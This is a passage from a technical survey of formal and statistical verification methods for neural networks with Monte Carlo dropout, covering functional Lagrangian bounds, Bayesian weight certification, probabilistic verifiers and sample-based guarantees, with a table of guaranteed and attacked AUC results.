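A gradient method tightens the bound by adjusting the coefficients of λ, and it runs for 1,000 steps in the dropout experiments. These steps can use approximate maxima because only the final evaluation needs exact maxima or upper bounds on them.

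### The 2021 dropout experiments

Berrada and colleagues tested whether dropout networks reliably give low confidence to unfamiliar images. They trained one network to classify MNIST digits and tested it on EMNIST, a related set of handwritten characters. They trained others on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. A detector flags an image as unfamiliar if the highest expected class probability is low, and an attacker may change each pixel slightly to raise that probability.

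The score is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the network is more confident about a random familiar image than about a random unfamiliar one. The guaranteed AUC uses proven upper bounds on the network's confidence in unfamiliar images. The AUC under attack uses the highest confidence an attack found, so the true worst-case AUC lies between the two. The baseline, bound propagation, considers every mask but ignores how likely each one is.

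| Network | Parameters | Change per pixel | Guaranteed AUC, bound propagation | Guaranteed AUC, functional Lagrangian | AUC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.1 million | 0.01 | 0.0% | 29.8% | 71.6% |
| LeNet | 0.1 million | 0.03 | 0.0% | 14.1% | 57.6% |
| LeNet | 0.1 million | 0.05 | 0.0% | 3.1% | 44.0% |
| VGG-16 | 83,000 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% |
| VGG-32 | 0.2 million | 0.001 | 0.0% | 25.8% | 64.7% |
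| VGG-64 | 0.5 million | 0.001 | 0.0% | 29.5% | 67.4% |

The number in each VGG name is the number of filters in the network's first layer. All three networks have four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, so they are much smaller than the VGG16 and VGG19 classifiers that Tran and colleagues tested. The paper lists 11.8 million neurons for VGG-64, but the layer sizes it gives add up to only about 92,000.

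The improvement over bound propagation is clear, and it added only 49 seconds to a median of 372 seconds per image on VGG-64. However, no dropout network had a guaranteed AUC above 30%, and random guessing has an AUC of 50%, so the results do not prove that any of these detectors is useful under attack.

The VGG models also have a convenient structure because dropout comes just before the last affine layer. The expected scores therefore equal the scores with dropout off, and only the softmax makes the average hard to bound. Networks with dropout in several layers would probably have much looser bounds, because the range covering all masks widens at each dropout layer. The paper's separate tests of robust classification used networks with Gaussian weights, not dropout.

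### Searching for safe sets of weights

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, bound the probability that a randomly drawn network is safe on the whole input set. They draw a weight vector, put a small box around it and propagate the box through the network together with the input set. If every output is safe, then every weight vector in the box is safe, and the box's probability counts towards a lower bound.

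This requirement is stricter than a low unsafe probability at each input. Suppose z₂ = 3 − z₁ in the example, the network outputs y without the ReLU, and safe outputs lie in [−3, 3]. The mask that keeps only z₁ fails when z₁ is above 1.5, and the mask that keeps only z₂ fails when z₁ is below 1.5. At most one of the four masks fails at any one input, so the safe probability at each input is at least 0.75. But only two masks are safe for every input, so a random mask is safe on the whole set with probability 0.5.

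Wicker and colleagues also bound the expected output. They divide the possible weights into sets, bound the output on each set, and average the bounds according to each set's probability. For one image of a speed-limit sign, they proved that the right class has a probability of at least 0.81 when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. Their largest network had 471,000 parameters, and they used adversarial training to get useful bounds on it.

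The boxes do not carry over directly to dropout, because a dropout distribution puts all its probability on separate points, one for each mask, whereas Gaussian weights give every small box some probability. A small box around one mask therefore contains only that mask. In a layer of 128 neurons with p = 0.2, even the most likely mask, which keeps every neuron, has a probability of about 4 in ten trillion.

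A version for dropout could fix some mask entries and leave the others free. In the original example with the ReLU, all masks that drop z₁ give an output of 0, so one check covers half the probability. Splitting the other half by whether the mask keeps z₂ gives upper bounds of 2 and 4. The average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5, which is exact. Without the second split, the bound is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, still better than the linear functional Lagrangian. In a large layer, however, the verifier would have to fix many entries before the bounds became tight, and each fixed entry doubles the number of cases.

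Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, study controllers that draw new weights at every step. Even if each independent step has only a 0.1% chance of an unsafe output, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is 63%. They verify safety for all weights in a box that extends the same distance around every mean weight, and then make the controller reject any weights outside it.

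For dropout, the mean weights are the weights with dropout off. With p = 0.5, a mask either doubles or removes each nonzero weight, so no mask's weights fall in a small box around the mean, and the controller would reject every draw. Rejection can still work if the verifier proves safety for a set of masks instead of a box. In the example, rejecting the mask that keeps only z₁ limits the output to at most 2. It also changes the distribution, which lowers the expected output from [0.5, 1.5] to [0, 2/3] and changes the uncertainty estimates.

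### Verifiers for random inputs

Many recent probabilistic verifiers assume that the input is random and the network is fixed, and bound the probability that the output is safe. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, split the input space into boxes, bound the outputs on each box and add up the probabilities of the boxes they can prove safe or unsafe. On a benchmark based on aircraft collision avoidance, their verifier took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, do the same for inputs with Gaussian noise, but choose the boxes to follow the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

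A result about random inputs does not cover an attacker, who can choose an unlikely input. Boetius and colleagues also explain that random weights are harder to handle than random inputs, because a network usually has far more weights than inputs. Dropout uses one random number per neuron, which puts it between the two.

For a fixed image, a verifier could treat the mask as the random input, since the values after dropout are an affine function of the mask. It could then split the masks into groups as described above. Covering a set of images is harder because the mask is random while the image can be any in the set, and these tools would need a way to treat the two differently.

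It is unclear whether any newer method improves on the 2021 dropout results. Recent work focuses on other kinds of randomness. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) gives tighter lower bounds on the probability of drawing safe weights. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) builds on the setting of Berrada and colleagues to certify variational autoencoders, which encode data as random values and reconstruct it. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) samples inputs and weights, and can bound the average outcome or the average of the worst outcomes. This sampling method might also work with dropout masks, but its guarantees hold only with a chosen probability.

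### What sampled masks can guarantee

Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested a sampling method on Monte Carlo dropout itself. They draw a mask, which gives an ordinary fixed network, and use an ordinary verifier to check that network on the whole input set. They repeat this with new masks and record the share that fail. To estimate the failure probability to within θ, with a chance of at most γ of being wrong, they need

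n > ln(2/γ)/(2θ²)

masks. With θ = γ = 0.075, this is 292. If the failure probability turns out to be close to 0 or 1, their method can stop after about 170 to 180.

Cardelli and colleagues applied this method to a network with 512 hidden neurons that separates the digits 1 and 7. The verifier was slow, so they let only a small part of each image vary. As the permitted change grew, the dropout network's estimated probability of robustness dropped sharply from 1 to 0, almost as it would for a fixed network. The probability changed more gradually for networks trained with two other Bayesian methods. They suggest that dropout may underestimate the network's uncertainty. For the full MNIST dataset and a larger network for traffic signs, they replaced the verifier with attacks, so those results do not cover the whole input set.

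The same approach can bound the expected output. For each sampled mask, a verifier computes an upper bound on a wrong class's probability over the whole input set. With 1,000 masks, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99.9% confidence that the expected probability at every input in the set is at most the average of these bounds plus 0.06. If the average is 0.30, the expected probability is at most 0.36. The bound may be loose because each mask can have a different worst input. Computing it also takes 1,000 runs of the verifier.

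Running the masks on individual inputs takes much less compute, but the guarantee covers only those inputs. *SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolbox that calculates how many samples such an estimate needs. For an error of 0.001 and 99.9% confidence, it requires 3,800,452 samples. A second method, which checks only whether the output is safe with probability 99.9%, needs 12,510. SAVER samples random inputs, but the formulas also apply to masks at one fixed input. Testing more inputs does not extend the guarantee to untested ones, since even a neighbouring input may behave differently.

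Sampling also cannot prove that failure is impossible. If 1,000 random masks all pass, the failure probability could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. In the earlier example where only one mask in a million fails, 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss it.

An engineer who needs a proof about the average the program computes can draw T masks once, store them and use them for every input. This produces a fixed network with T branches, which an existing verifier can analyse without reasoning about random masks. Layers before the first dropout layer are the same in every branch, so in a network like VGG-64 only the final layers need copying. The verifier must keep track of the values that the branches share, and it must handle the softmax if the program averages class probabilities. The proof covers the deployed system only while the program uses the stored masks.
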